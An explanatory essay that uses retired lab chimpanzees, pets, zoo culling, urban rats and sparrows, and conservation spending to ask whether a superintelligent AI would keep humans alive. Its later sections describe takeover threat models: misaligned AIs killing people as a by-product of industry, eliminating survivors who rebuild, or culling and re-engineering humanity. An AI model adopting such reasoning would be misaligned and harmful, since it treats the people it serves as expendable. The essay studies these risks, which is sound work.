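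In April 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, announced a plan to replace animal tests of monoclonal antibodies, drugs made of identical copies of one immune protein. It wants companies to use computer models, lab-grown miniature human organs, and data from patients abroad instead. Many of these antibodies act only on human molecules, so a monkey's reaction reveals little about a patient's. The agency mentioned animal welfare, but it also promised safer drugs, faster development and lower costs.

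Better methods do not end animal testing until the people who need the data trust them. British law requires scientists to use an alternative once it gives regulators the same confidence as the animal test, but companies may still have to test on animals to satisfy regulators abroad. In 2025, British procedures on dogs rose by 9% and on monkeys by 15%, mostly for safety testing. In the EU, the use of animals to test industrial chemicals is slowly increasing.

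### The retired chimpanzees

Chimpanzees were once valuable to medical researchers because they are so similar to humans. In 2011 an expert panel convened for the US government concluded that most research on them was unnecessary, and in 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, decided to keep only 50 in reserve. Over the next two and a half years it approved no new medical research on them. When NIH (2015) gave up the reserve colony, it cited "significantly reduced demand" for chimpanzees and added that research on other primates would continue.

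Killing the retired research chimpanzees would have been cheapest, but a law Congress passed in 2000 forbade this except for the animals' own good and created a sanctuary system for them. NIH began moving them to Chimp Haven, a forested sanctuary in Louisiana. In 2019 it announced that 44 elderly chimpanzees would stay at a base in Alamogordo, New Mexico. Officials later explained that they were too frail to move or had bonded with a sick companion, according to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps*. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NIH changed its mind because the chimpanzees' longtime caregivers were about to retire and would be hard to replace. One chimpanzee, Patricia, died during the move, apparently from the anaesthetic, but the others settled in well.

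Retirement is less certain for monkeys. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, is ending its monkey research, and in June 2026 it asked accredited sanctuaries to take about 160 macaques, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) of NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments. Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* reports one researcher's fear that the agency would halt experiments midway and lose the findings they could have produced.

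The primate centre at Oregon Health & Science University has about 4,500 animals. The university spent months negotiating with NIH about turning the centre into a sanctuary. The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to downsize monkey colony, pivot to non-animal models* reports that the university's president, who had earlier said there was no federal money for a sanctuary, told staff in July 2026 that it would not happen. The board voted instead to "substantially reduce" the colony. Animals that no longer interest scientists need another source of funding, and 4,500 monkeys cost far more to keep than 160.

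### Would a curious AI keep people?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make an AI safe. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe." He compared people to chimpanzees, which humans could hunt to extinction but don't, because humans are glad they exist. That July, while launching his AI company, xAI, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

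This argument has some merit. Earth is the only place known to have life, let alone languages and music. Humanity also uses a tiny share of the matter and energy that a superintelligence could eventually reach. An AI that wanted to understand everything would be foolish to destroy its only known example of a civilisation for a small gain in raw materials.

But a curious AI could study humanity with far fewer than eight billion people. A random sample of a million people, or one in 8,000, is enough to measure any percentage to within about 0.1 points. Musk could reply that a sample would miss the most interesting things about humanity, such as cities, wars and fashions, which arise only when huge numbers of people interact. That would justify keeping many more people, but it is hard to say why the AI would need to keep everyone.

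Researchers can be very interested in their subjects and still treat them badly. Laboratory mice are among the most closely studied animals, and to get clear results scientists breed them to be uniform, keep them in small cages and give them diseases. People have also treated other people this way. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors followed about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn how the disease progressed, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment.

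An AI might prefer to study people as field biologists study wild animals, by watching without interfering. At Gombe, in Tanzania, Jane Goodall cut back on feeding bananas to chimpanzees after finding that it made them more aggressive. An AI that studied people this way is the most favourable case for Musk's argument, because it would have to leave them alone to see how they behave undisturbed. But it would also have no reason to cure their diseases or stop their wars. Its other research, on physics or distant galaxies, might need enormous computers and telescopes that use energy and land people also need.

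A superintelligence's interest in people might not last, either. It would learn faster than human scientists and start with an immense body of human writing. If its models predicted people well enough, it might no longer need them, just as hospitals stopped needing frogs for pregnancy tests once better tests were available. People keep producing new things, so an AI could stay curious about them indefinitely, but it might find whatever it could build in their place more interesting.

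Musk's own comparison suggests that curiosity without care is not enough. When curiosity about laboratory chimpanzees ran out, they were protected by a law that Congress had passed because people cared what happened to them. Being glad that an animal exists is a different motive from wanting to learn from it. Curiosity alone would give an AI a reason to keep only some people, and only for some time. Developers would also have to know how to make curiosity an AI's only goal, which is as hard as the problem Soares describes of making an AI care about people.

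### Pets

Affection seems a safer basis for survival than usefulness in research, which can end when a better source of information becomes available. The American Veterinary Medical Association estimated that Americans kept about 90 million dogs and 74 million cats in 2024. Many live in comfort, but their owners decide when they go outside, and most never breed because they have been neutered.

People's affection for pets has also changed the animals' bodies. Many buyers like flat-faced dogs, so breeders have shortened the skulls of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs. The soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match and partly blocks the airway, so many of these dogs struggle to breathe after light exercise and overheat on warm days. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) found that French bulldogs in Britain lived for a median of 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 for all dogs. Katy Evans and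 Vicki Adams (2010) found that vets delivered more than 80% of French bulldog and bulldog litters by caesarean.

Most owners of these dogs love them, and many do not notice the harm. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2012) surveyed owners of dogs with clear signs of obstructed breathing, and 58% said their dog had no breathing problem. Some thought the snorting was normal for the breed. The French bulldog became the most commonly registered breed in the United States in 2022, long after vets had started warning about its health.

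People also tend to grow fond of particular animals. American shelters took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2024 and killed about 600,000 of them, many because nobody had adopted them. By common estimates, shelters killed more than ten million a year in the early 1970s, and neutering and adoption campaigns have greatly reduced that number. Still, the animals shelters kill are much like the ones in people's homes, and they die because nobody is fond of them in particular.

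An AI that was fond of people might look after those it knew and pay little attention to others. If it could influence which people had children, it might also favour traits it enjoyed without noticing the harm they caused, as some owners mistake a dog's struggle for breath for a charming snore.

### Zoos and their surplus animals

Zoos have little room, and their animals live long and breed well without predators or hunger. Zoos also try to preserve each species' genetic variety, which small groups lose by chance. A population with N breeding animals, all contributing equally, loses about 1/(2N) of its variety each generation. With 50 breeding animals the loss is 1% per generation, so about 90% remains after ten generations. With 12 animals only about 65% remains. Managers therefore exchange animals between zoos and try to have every family contribute equally. An animal whose close relatives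 have already bred adds almost no variety and takes up space that an animal with fewer relatives in the population could use.

In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe named Marius because the European breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with similar genes. The zoo dissected him in front of visitors and fed much of the carcass to its lions. Other zoos had offered to take him, but Copenhagen argued that any free place should go to a giraffe with rarer genes. That year the head of the European zoo association estimated that its members killed 3,000 to 5,000 healthy animals of all kinds annually.

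American zoos rely more on contraception. This avoids killing animals, but it can cause lasting infertility and stops them from raising young, which takes up much of their time in the wild. Researchers led by the University of Zurich have also warned that widespread contraception is making zoo populations older.

Nuremberg Zoo tried contraception on its Guinea baboons and found that the treated females never became fertile again, so it stopped in 2018. By 2025 it had 43 baboons in an enclosure meant for 25, and they were injuring each other more often. The zoo's *Baboon Population Management* explains that since 2011 the zoo had found places elsewhere for only 16, all at other zoos. It turned down or could not confirm offers from four countries, mostly because it could not learn how the animals would live there. It could not release them in West Africa because no suitable protected area was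 available. On 29 July 2025 the zoo killed twelve baboons, gave samples to researchers and fed the meat to its predators.

German law forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause, and prosecutors received hundreds of criminal complaints, according to DW. A spokesperson for the group Pro Wildlife told Euronews (2025) that the killing was avoidable and, in the group's view, unlawful. The zoo replies that wild Guinea baboons are declining, that only 278 live in European association zoos, and that sterilising all of its own would end a population that the species may one day need. This explains why it didn't sterilise every baboon, but not why it didn't sterilise more. The zoo says mating and raising young matter to the whole group's social life, which implies that preserving the group's normal life was worth the deaths of some of its members.

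### The Arabian oryx

Captive breeding can also rescue a species. As cars and rifles spread across Arabia, hunters killed the Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, faster than it could breed. In 1962 conservationists began gathering a few wild and captive oryx, and they assembled a founding herd of nine at the Phoenix Zoo in Arizona. Hunters shot the last known wild oryx in Oman in 1972. The herd's descendants went to other zoos, and in 1982 the first of them returned to the Omani desert.

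Even nine founders can be expected to carry about 94% of the genetic variety in the population they came from, because the expected loss is 1/(2 × 9), or about 6%. Zookeepers had to let the herd grow quickly to keep that variety. By the mid-1990s about 400 oryx lived wild in Oman. Poachers then caught so many alive to sell to private collectors that the wild herd collapsed. Other countries released oryx too, and in 2011 the IUCN moved the species to "vulnerable", the first time it had done so for an animal that was once extinct in the wild.

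By the same measure, 500 unrelated people would carry about 99.9% of humanity's genetic variety, though they would lack many rare gene variants. An AI that aimed only to keep humans from dying out could therefore do so by preserving a population the size of a village.

The oryx did better than that because their keepers wanted them to live in the wild. Most captive animals will never be released, and a kind keeper with limited space has to decide how many to have. Chimp Haven does not breed its chimpanzees, so NIH's former research animals will live comfortably but leave no descendants. Nuremberg Zoo lets its baboons raise young and kills some when it runs out of space. An AI that was fond of people but had set aside only a small area for them would face the same choice. Unlike the zoo, it could probably enlarge that area, but whether it did would depend on what else it wanted the land for.

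## Species that live off human settlements unasked

The Arabian oryx survived because people cared enough to breed it, but the brown rat has needed no such help, because the way people build, farm and throw things away happens to suit it. Biologists call wild species that thrive around human settlements synanthropic. Some people hope that humans could survive similarly in a world run by a far more capable AI, living on whatever it left over or ignored.

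### Synanthropic, domestic, feral and invasive animals

Unlike domestic animals, synanthropic ones breed without human control. Feral animals, such as city pigeons, do too, but they descend from domestic ones. An invasive species spreads through a region where it did not evolve and does damage there. One animal can fit several of these descriptions, and the rats that reached remote islands on ships were both synanthropic and invasive. But stoats and European rabbits, which are invasive in many countries, show little inclination to use what people provide, according to *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments* (Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues, 2016).

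Hulme-Beaman and colleagues use "synanthropic" more narrowly than most writers, for populations that live among people without relying on them. Garden blackbirds, which move freely between gardens and nearby woods, are an example. They call a population that depends on what people create "anthrodependent". How close an animal lives to people doesn't reliably show whether it depends on them. Kestrels that roost on buildings don't depend on them, but some brown rats on farmland travel three to six kilometres a night to feed at rubbish tips.

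Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, propose testing whether a population depends on humans by seeing whether it dies out or shrinks a great deal when human resources disappear. During Singapore's COVID-19 lockdown, the number of pigeons at its open-air food centres fell by more than half, probably because diners had stopped dropping food. Some of those pigeons may have gone elsewhere.

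St Kilda, a group of islands west of Scotland, had a form of house mouse that lived nowhere else. These mice depended on people and had no other settlement to move to, so they died out within a few years after the last 36 residents left in 1930. The islands' field mice, which did not depend on people, are still there.

### What helps an animal live beside people

Settlements offer plenty of food, but a harvest can strip a field within days, and a builder can demolish a colony's shelter in a morning. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues argue that such sudden losses favour animals that can rebuild their numbers from a few survivors. House mice have large litters all year round, and a brown rat can breed at about three months old. *Population fluctuations and synanthropy explain transmission risk in rodent-borne zoonoses* supports the argument. It compares 269 rodent species and reports that those whose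 numbers swing widely were more likely to be synanthropic (living around people).

Animals that eat almost anything and tolerate crowding also do better in settlements. House mice defend territories when food is plentiful and wander when it is scarce. Solitary animals that insist on a large territory do badly.

Small animals can hide in a wall and need very little food. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite an estimate that each New Yorker drops about 2.6 kilograms of food in the street a year, which comes to about 57 tonnes a day for eight million people. That could feed 1.9 million rats if each ate 30 grams a day, but fewer than 30,000 people eating two kilograms each. Large animals can live off cities too, but not in large numbers. Around fifty leopards, some as heavy as a person, live in and around a national park in Mumbai, where they eat many of the stray dogs that feed on the city's rubbish.

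### Counting animals that hide

Nobody knows how many rats and mice live alongside people. For Britain, the Mammal Society's *British mammals' fight for survival* (2018) gives about 7 million brown rats and 5 million house mice, but states that the real numbers could be "much higher or lower". A nature column in the Morning Star gives 82 million and 76 million.

According to a popular myth, New York has as many rats as people, or about eight million. *Eight million rats in New York?* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that Jonathan Auerbach, then a doctoral student in statistics, tested this with the capture-recapture method. Biologists using this method mark and release the animals they catch, then later catch a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch was about half the population.

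Auerbach applied the idea to city lots where people had reported rats, and estimated that rats lived on 40,500 lots. He assumed one colony of 40 to 50 rats per lot, which gives 1.6 to 2 million rats. *Are there as many rats as people in New York City?* (2014) reports that he considered two million extremely generous. Business Insider's *A Researcher Figured Out How Many Rats Are In NYC* gives a margin of plus or minus 150,000. That is surely too narrow, because raising the assumed colony size from 40 to 50 adds about 400,000 rats, and the estimate leaves out any that live underground.

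Changes in rat numbers are easier to measure than totals. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) uses public complaints and inspections from 16 cities, covering 7 to 17 years in each. Rats increased in 11 cities and decreased in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans. The increases were larger in cities that had warmed more, had less greenery or were more crowded. Richardson and colleagues suggest that warming gives rats more time to forage and breed in the cooler months. Their data give this explanation little support, since sightings did not rise faster in winter than in summer. Sixteen cities are also too few to separate several possible causes with much confidence.

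Birds are easier to see, but counting them still involves a lot of guesswork. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, ranked the house sparrow first among wild birds, at 1.6 billion. They estimated how birdwatchers' reports relate to actual densities for 724 well-studied species and applied the result to the rest. Their total for all birds is very uncertain, with a median estimate of 50 billion and a mean of 428 billion. Other researchers rank the red-billed quelea first, at about 1.5 billion, and it may well outnumber the sparrow.

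People often say there are 400 million city pigeons worldwide, but nobody has counted them properly. Their numbers depend much more on food than on how many of them people kill. In Basel, Switzerland, the authorities killed about 100,000 pigeons between 1961 and 1985 with no lasting effect. The city then persuaded residents to feed them less, and within about four years the flocks had shrunk by roughly half.

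### The decline of the house sparrow

House sparrows began living alongside people about 10,000 years ago, according to *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* (Hanson, Mathews and colleagues, 2020). They spread with farming. People also released them on other continents, and an 1851 release in New York succeeded. The species now occupies about 77 million square kilometres, roughly half the world's land. Some local populations died out after people left.

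City sparrows once ate oats that spilled from horses' nosebags and undigested grain in horse dung. When cars replaced horses in the early twentieth century, sparrows became much scarcer in many cities.

A second decline began in Europe in the 1970s. *Abundance decline in the avifauna of the European Union* (Burns, Eaton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the EU has lost 560 to 620 million breeding birds since 1980. House sparrows account for about 250 million of these, and their numbers have roughly halved. Rare Bird Alert's *Dawn Chorus fading as UK songbird numbers continue to fall* reports that the UK population in 2025 was the lowest since monitoring began. Sparrows in Wales have done better than those in England, according to BTO's *The Breeding Bird Survey 2024*.

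On farms, more efficient harvesting and storage leave less spilled grain for the birds. Newer buildings may have fewer gaps where the birds can nest. Hanson and colleagues list both among the proposed causes of the decline, along with disease, pollution, pesticides and predators, and note that researchers still disagree.

The decline in towns is harder to explain. Countryfile's *‘Common or garden’ not so common any more, finds RSPB* mentions food shortage, avian malaria and air pollution as possible causes. Sparrow chicks need insects, so Will Peach and colleagues tested whether a lack of them was to blame by giving mealworms to sparrow colonies in London. The parents raised more young, but the number of adults hardly rose, so a lack of insects cannot be the whole explanation.

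The farmers who bought better combine harvesters had nothing against sparrows. They saw spilled grain as a loss, and farmers who get better at their work will spill less. This is a general reason to expect animals that live on waste to lose food as the people around them become more efficient, though rising rat numbers in many cities show that this doesn't always happen.

### How city animals adapt

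Some animals adjust to people through behaviour. House sparrows in Panama, where they had lived for only about 40 years, eat unfamiliar foods more quickly than sparrows in New Jersey, where the species has lived much longer. Hanson and colleagues report a similar difference in Kenya between sparrows at the edge of their expanding range and those nearer its centre. This could be because bolder birds are more likely to settle new places, or because birds in a new place learn to be less fussy.

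Biologists raise animals from different places under the same conditions to separate inherited differences from the effects of experience. Jesko Partecke and colleagues (2006) hand-reared blackbird chicks from Munich and from a forest. The city birds later released less stress hormone when people handled them. This suggests an inherited difference, although something in the nest before the researchers collected the chicks could also have caused it.

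Genes provide more direct evidence. Mark Ravinet and colleagues (2018) compared house sparrows with the Bactrianus sparrow, a Central Asian relative that avoids people. One of the clearest differences was in a stretch of DNA that includes a gene for digesting starch, which makes sense for a bird that lives on grain. The German cockroach, a small brown species common in kitchens, has no known wild population. Qian Tang and colleagues (2024) used its DNA to trace it to an Asian cockroach that moved into human settlements about 2,100 years ago.

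Attempts to kill these animals have also changed them. Brown rats resistant to the poison warfarin turned up in Scotland in 1958, within about a decade of its introduction. Pest controllers used to bait cockroach traps with glucose, until some populations began refusing it. In 2013 Ayako Wada-Katsumata and colleagues found that glucose now set off these cockroaches' bitter-taste cells. Because cockroaches breed so quickly, a mutation like this can spread through a population within a few years, rather than the centuries it would take in people.

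### Could people live in the gaps of an AI's world?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, that people could last alongside a superintelligent AI only if it found them useful or cared about them. City rats are a good counterexample, since they survive even though most people have no use for them and would be glad to see them gone.

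In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread that even an AI determined to kill everyone would find it very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But he found that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

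People lack most of the traits that help rats survive. A person weighs about 200 times as much as a rat and needs far more food. A city's rats can recover from a poisoning campaign within months. A human population that lost 95% of its members would need about a century to recover, even if it grew by 3% a year, which is very fast.

People were ingenious enough to settle the Arctic with stone tools and fur clothing, and they can grow food instead of waiting for scraps. But this ingenuity could also put them in danger. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, says an AI might ignore people in remote places because they would pose no threat, at least until they began rebuilding civilisation. The survivors would then have to feed themselves without becoming advanced enough for the AI to see them as a threat.

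The bigger problem is whether people would find anything to live on in places built for machines. Rats do well in cities largely because they need much the same things as people. Both are mammals that eat almost anything, so a city that supports people always has food, water and breathable air at a bearable temperature. Machines need none of this for themselves, though they might need some of it for other reasons. A data centre, for example, gives off plenty of heat but contains no food except what technicians bring in.

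*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes an AI whose industry grows until power plants and factories cover the Earth's surface and their waste heat scorches it. It concludes that "we can't inhabit most possible technological artifacts." People could build sealed shelters, but these would need supplies from outside. A nuclear submarine makes its own air and fresh water, but has to return to port after a few months because the crew runs out of food.

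This argument depends on the AI wanting to expand so far. If it built modestly, or mostly in space, people might keep large parts of the Earth, much as Arctic foxes have kept the tundra. But surviving the first decades would be little evidence of long-term safety. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans, so it need not hurry.

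In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if misaligned AIs took over and had no reason to keep people alive, people would die as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks keeping them alive would probably delay that growth by less than a year and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough for the AIs to spare them. He guesses that about half of all people would die after such a takeover, with around a 25% chance of extinction.

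Both figures depend heavily on Greenblatt's view that AIs would probably care at least slightly about people, and a commenter on the post puts the chance of that at only 10–15%. Greenblatt adds that an AI that cared only slightly might still boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. Those people would be like zoo animals, dependent on a keeper for all their food and air.

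## Why people protect wild species and wild land

An animal in a nature reserve, unlike one in a zoo, feeds itself and mainly needs people to leave it alone. Governments now count nearly a fifth of the world's land as protected. Some people hope that a far more capable AI would likewise leave humans room to live in their own way because it thought they were worth keeping. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why people protect nature and how much they give up to do it.

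### Motives for conservation

Some conservation is self-interested. In the 1990s New York City faced a bill of several billion dollars for a plant to filter its drinking water. Officials found it cheaper to buy land in the Catskill Mountains and pay farmers there to keep the streams clean. In 2016 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed leaving half the planet to nature. According to The Nature of Cities' *Half-Earth Cities*, he reasoned that the living world might otherwise lose its ability to support human societies. People also protect species that have no use now but might have one later, for example as a source of drugs. Economists call this option value.

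Recreation can make an animal worth more alive than dead. Tourists spent about $2.1 billion in 2008 to see whales and dolphins, according to Harvard Magazine's *Endangered Species Economics* (2011). Many of them watched species that whalers had hunted close to extinction.

Beauty and national pride often go together. The historian Alfred Runte argued that nineteenth-century Americans, who had no ancient cathedrals to rival Europe's, took pride in the cliffs of Yosemite and the geysers of Yellowstone. In 1940 Congress protected the bald eagle as a symbol of American freedom. The law did not cover the territory of Alaska, which paid a bounty on eagles into the early 1950s because fishermen blamed them for eating salmon.

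Some people protect places and species out of religious duty, whether or not they are useful. Villagers in parts of India have kept sacred groves standing for centuries. Pope Francis wrote that because of people, thousands of species would no longer give glory to God by existing. Scientific American's *An Atlas for the End of the World* quotes his conclusion: "We have no such right."

Many people also think species matter even if nobody ever uses, sees or worships them. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every remaining animal and plant before dying. No human would lose anything, yet most people feel this would be wrong. If an AI valued humanity in this way, people would have some protection even when they were of no use to it. But this motive is hard to detect in people's spending.

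### How much land and sea people protect

In 2022 governments agreed to protect at least 30% of the world's land and 30% of its sea by 2030. By August 2026 they had protected 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea, according to Protected Planet, the website of the official database. Only 1.66% of the high seas, which belong to no country and make up over 60% of the ocean's surface, was protected in April, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). Countries' current pledges fall well short of 30%, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026).

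The official totals include more than parks. The Government of Canada lists drinking-water catchments, fishery closures and restricted military land among the areas that can count if they conserve wildlife over the long term. The rules also vary widely. Almost nobody may enter the strictest reserves, while Britain's national parks contain villages and sheep farms. Only 3.3% of the ocean is off-limits, according to CMSCOMS's *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026).

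Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* reports that fewer than 7% of protected areas have published any assessment of how well their managers protect them. It also cites a study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, 73% of which lost habitat between 2003 and 2019, but the total loss was about 1.14 million square kilometres, or roughly 5% of the land now protected. Stricter reserves lost less, though their location may explain part of the difference. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that countries tend to put protected areas on high, steep land far from roads and cities, where few people wanted to farm, so governments have given up less than the share of land they protect suggests.

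Spending is a better measure of how much people are willing to give up. About $220 billion went to nature-based projects in 2023, according to the UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025). That was 0.2% of world product, which was about $106 trillion. The $220 billion includes projects aimed mainly at climate change or damaged soil. A 2020 report from the Paulson Institute, an American research group, estimated conservation spending alone at $124 billion to $143 billion for 2019, about 0.15% of world product.

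This share may rise as the world grows richer, but people still spend far more on damaging nature. BusinessGreen's *Study* (2026) reports a UN finding that investment that harms nature exceeds spending on nature by 30 to one, which would put the harmful investment at around 6% of world economic output. Much of that money pays for energy, food and buildings, but wild species that depend on human goodwill still rely on a motive that attracts far less funding.

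### How well conservation works

The money people do spend on conservation achieves a good deal. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented*, tried to count the species that would have died out between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They began with species that had fallen below 250 mature animals at some point, and kept those that still faced threats and had received help. After experts reviewed the list, 39 bird species and 21 mammal species remained.

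The team asked 28 people to judge the birds and 26 to judge the mammals. Each privately estimated the chance that a species would have died out in the wild without help. They then saw the group's results, discussed every species by phone and could change their answers. The researchers' lower total includes species with a median estimate of at least 90%, and their upper total includes those above 50%. Both totals include nine species that had survived only in captivity.

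By this estimate, conservation prevented the extinction of 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species. Another 15 species died out or probably did, so without conservation there would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as many extinctions. The survivors include the Iberian lynx, which has recovered from fewer than 100 adults to more than 2,000 animals, and the vaquita, a porpoise in the Gulf of California with about ten left.

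These numbers are expert judgements about what would have happened without conservation. The experts were all co-authors of the paper, and people who work in conservation might overrate its effect. However, the method ignored every species that conservation had kept above 250 adults, which makes the count too low. Conservation probably prevented a few dozen extinctions, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

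*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies, containing 665 trials, comparing places or populations that received help with similar ones that did not. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. The method suits questions such as whether removing rats helps seabirds, but successful projects may be more likely to be published, which would inflate the average result.

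Some projects failed because they changed more than their managers expected. Good Good Good's *New study* describes protected sites off New South Wales, Australia, where seahorses became scarcer because the octopuses and other predators that eat them also thrived under protection. Newer projects tended to do better than older ones, so conservationists seem to be learning. An AI that wanted to protect humans would presumably learn faster.

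### Which species people choose to save

People put more effort into protecting some species than others. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), Metrick and Weitzman analysed which species the US government protected and how much it spent on each. They compared scientific traits, such as how endangered a species was and how few close relatives it had, with what they called visceral ones, such as its size and whether people saw it as a higher form of life. The visceral traits mattered much more. An earlier version of the work gave the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as examples of species that received a lot of attention though they were not especially endangered.

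High Country News describes a national survey by Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago in which Americans supported the right of all species to exist. But when he asked about 247 endangered or threatened animals, they favoured eagles, whooping cranes and grizzlies most, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels least. The government was spending nearly $5 million per animal on the Florida panther. Hance (2008), in *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first*, reports that an analysis of 60 studies of what people would pay to save a species found that its attractiveness was the most important factor.

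The pattern extends beyond the United States. Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined more than 14,000 conservation projects from 1992 to 2016, with nearly $2 billion in total funding. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025), 83% of the money went to vertebrates and 6.6% to invertebrates, which make up the great majority of animal species. Guénard says in Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, 'Charismatic' Vertebrates* that almost 94% of threatened species received nothing, while nearly a third of the money went to species that were not threatened.

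Conservationists can partly defend favouring the animals people like. A reserve for tigers also protects the beetles and frogs in the same forest, and a tiger on a poster raises money that a beetle would not. But these reserves don't help species that live where there are no tigers, and the beetles inside them survive only because they happen to live near an animal people like. Humans tend to assume that an AI that preserved some species would value humans the way people value tigers.

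### People who lived on protected land

Governments have also protected animals by driving out people. In 1991 Uganda created two national parks for mountain gorillas, Bwindi and Mgahinga, and evicted the Batwa, who had hunted and gathered in those forests for generations. Few received any compensation. Across the border, the Congolese government had expelled thousands of Batwa from another gorilla park, Kahuzi-Biega, in the 1970s. In 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that the government had violated their rights.

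Conservation did not require evictions everywhere. According to Campaign for Nature, Indigenous and traditional territories could cover more than a third of the world's land, and they include many of the places richest in wildlife. Under the 2022 agreement, governments should respect the rights of the people who live there. But the Batwa's experience is a warning about any AI that valued nature in general. If it cared more about gorillas than about people, it might protect the gorillas at people's expense.

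### Would an AI preserve humans?

The argument that an AI would preserve humans runs roughly like this:

1. People have great power over wild species and could do without most of them.
2. They still make some effort to keep those species alive, and they are getting better at it.
3. A superintelligent AI could protect humans far more easily than people can protect gorillas.
4. So it would probably keep humans alive and let them live in their own way.

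Protecting people would be easy for a superintelligent AI, but that doesn't mean it would want to. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the human wish to preserve nature looks like a peculiarity of human minds. They expect an AI to end up with strange, complicated desires of its own, and see no particular reason why this wish would be one of them.

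Most of the motives for conservation give little reason to expect that an AI would protect people. An AI would not enjoy whale watching, and it would have no national emblem to protect unless its makers gave it something like patriotism. It would have its own view of what is beautiful. Usefulness would protect people only while they were useful. Option value is the motive most likely to carry over, because any planner that is unsure what it will need later has a reason not to destroy what it can't replace. But an AI might satisfy that motive by keeping stored DNA and a good archive instead of living people.

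The main counterargument is that an AI trained on human writing might acquire people's attachment to nature. This is possible, and even a weak attachment might be enough to protect people if doing so took almost none of the AI's resources. But human writing also contains many arguments for clearing forests, and people spend only 0.2% of world product on conservation, which suggests that their own attachment is fairly weak.

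### Would a preserving AI leave people as they are?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that did have this wish might not leave people alone. People would not preserve all of nature unchanged if they could choose. The larvae of jewel wasps, like screwworm maggots, eat their hosts alive. With good enough technology, the two authors suggest, people would at least anaesthetise the hosts, or alter the wasps to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might likewise abhor some human states of mind and breed people without them. Yudkowsky and Soares give music and loneliness as examples.

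They are probably right about most people. Even most of Kaebnick's group favoured wiping out the screwworm. But many conservationists, whose wish to preserve is strongest, would object to redesigning the wasp. Michael Soulé, a founder of conservation biology, wrote in 1985 that conservation and animal welfare are distinct and should stay politically separate. The philosopher Holmes Rolston valued the natural process that produced living things, including its predators and parasites. In October 2025 IUCN's members narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species.

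So a wish to preserve does not always lead to editing, and an AI with Rolston's values might leave people as they are. This weakens the second reply but is not very reassuring, because conservationists who refuse to alter a species will often kill members of it to protect the rest of nature. Managers of Kruger National Park, in South Africa, killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 because they thought the herds were damaging the park. An AI that took the same view of the whole Earth might well decide that eight billion humans were too many.

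Conservationists also genetically modify species to save them. American scientists have added a wheat gene to the chestnut tree so that it can survive a fungus that killed billions of chestnuts. An AI could use the same reasoning to justify making people less aggressive, on the grounds that they might otherwise destroy themselves.

The comparison with wasps would also be closer if it used cruelty and factory farming instead of music and loneliness. People want to change the wasp because it hurts other animals, and neither music nor loneliness does that. An AI that sympathised with chickens might see humans much as humans see the screwworm, and some people would welcome a change that ended factory farming. But people would be relying on the AI to agree with them about which human traits were bad, and its wish to preserve humanity would not guarantee that agreement.

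### A world of preserves in "AI 2040"

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*, which presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By 2036 they have divided the world into three kinds of territory: huge industrial zones where robots work, "arcologies" (tall, self-contained buildings surrounded by nature) where many people live, and historic and nature preserves, which cover the remaining 99% of the world. Paris, New York and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025 but have more tourists.

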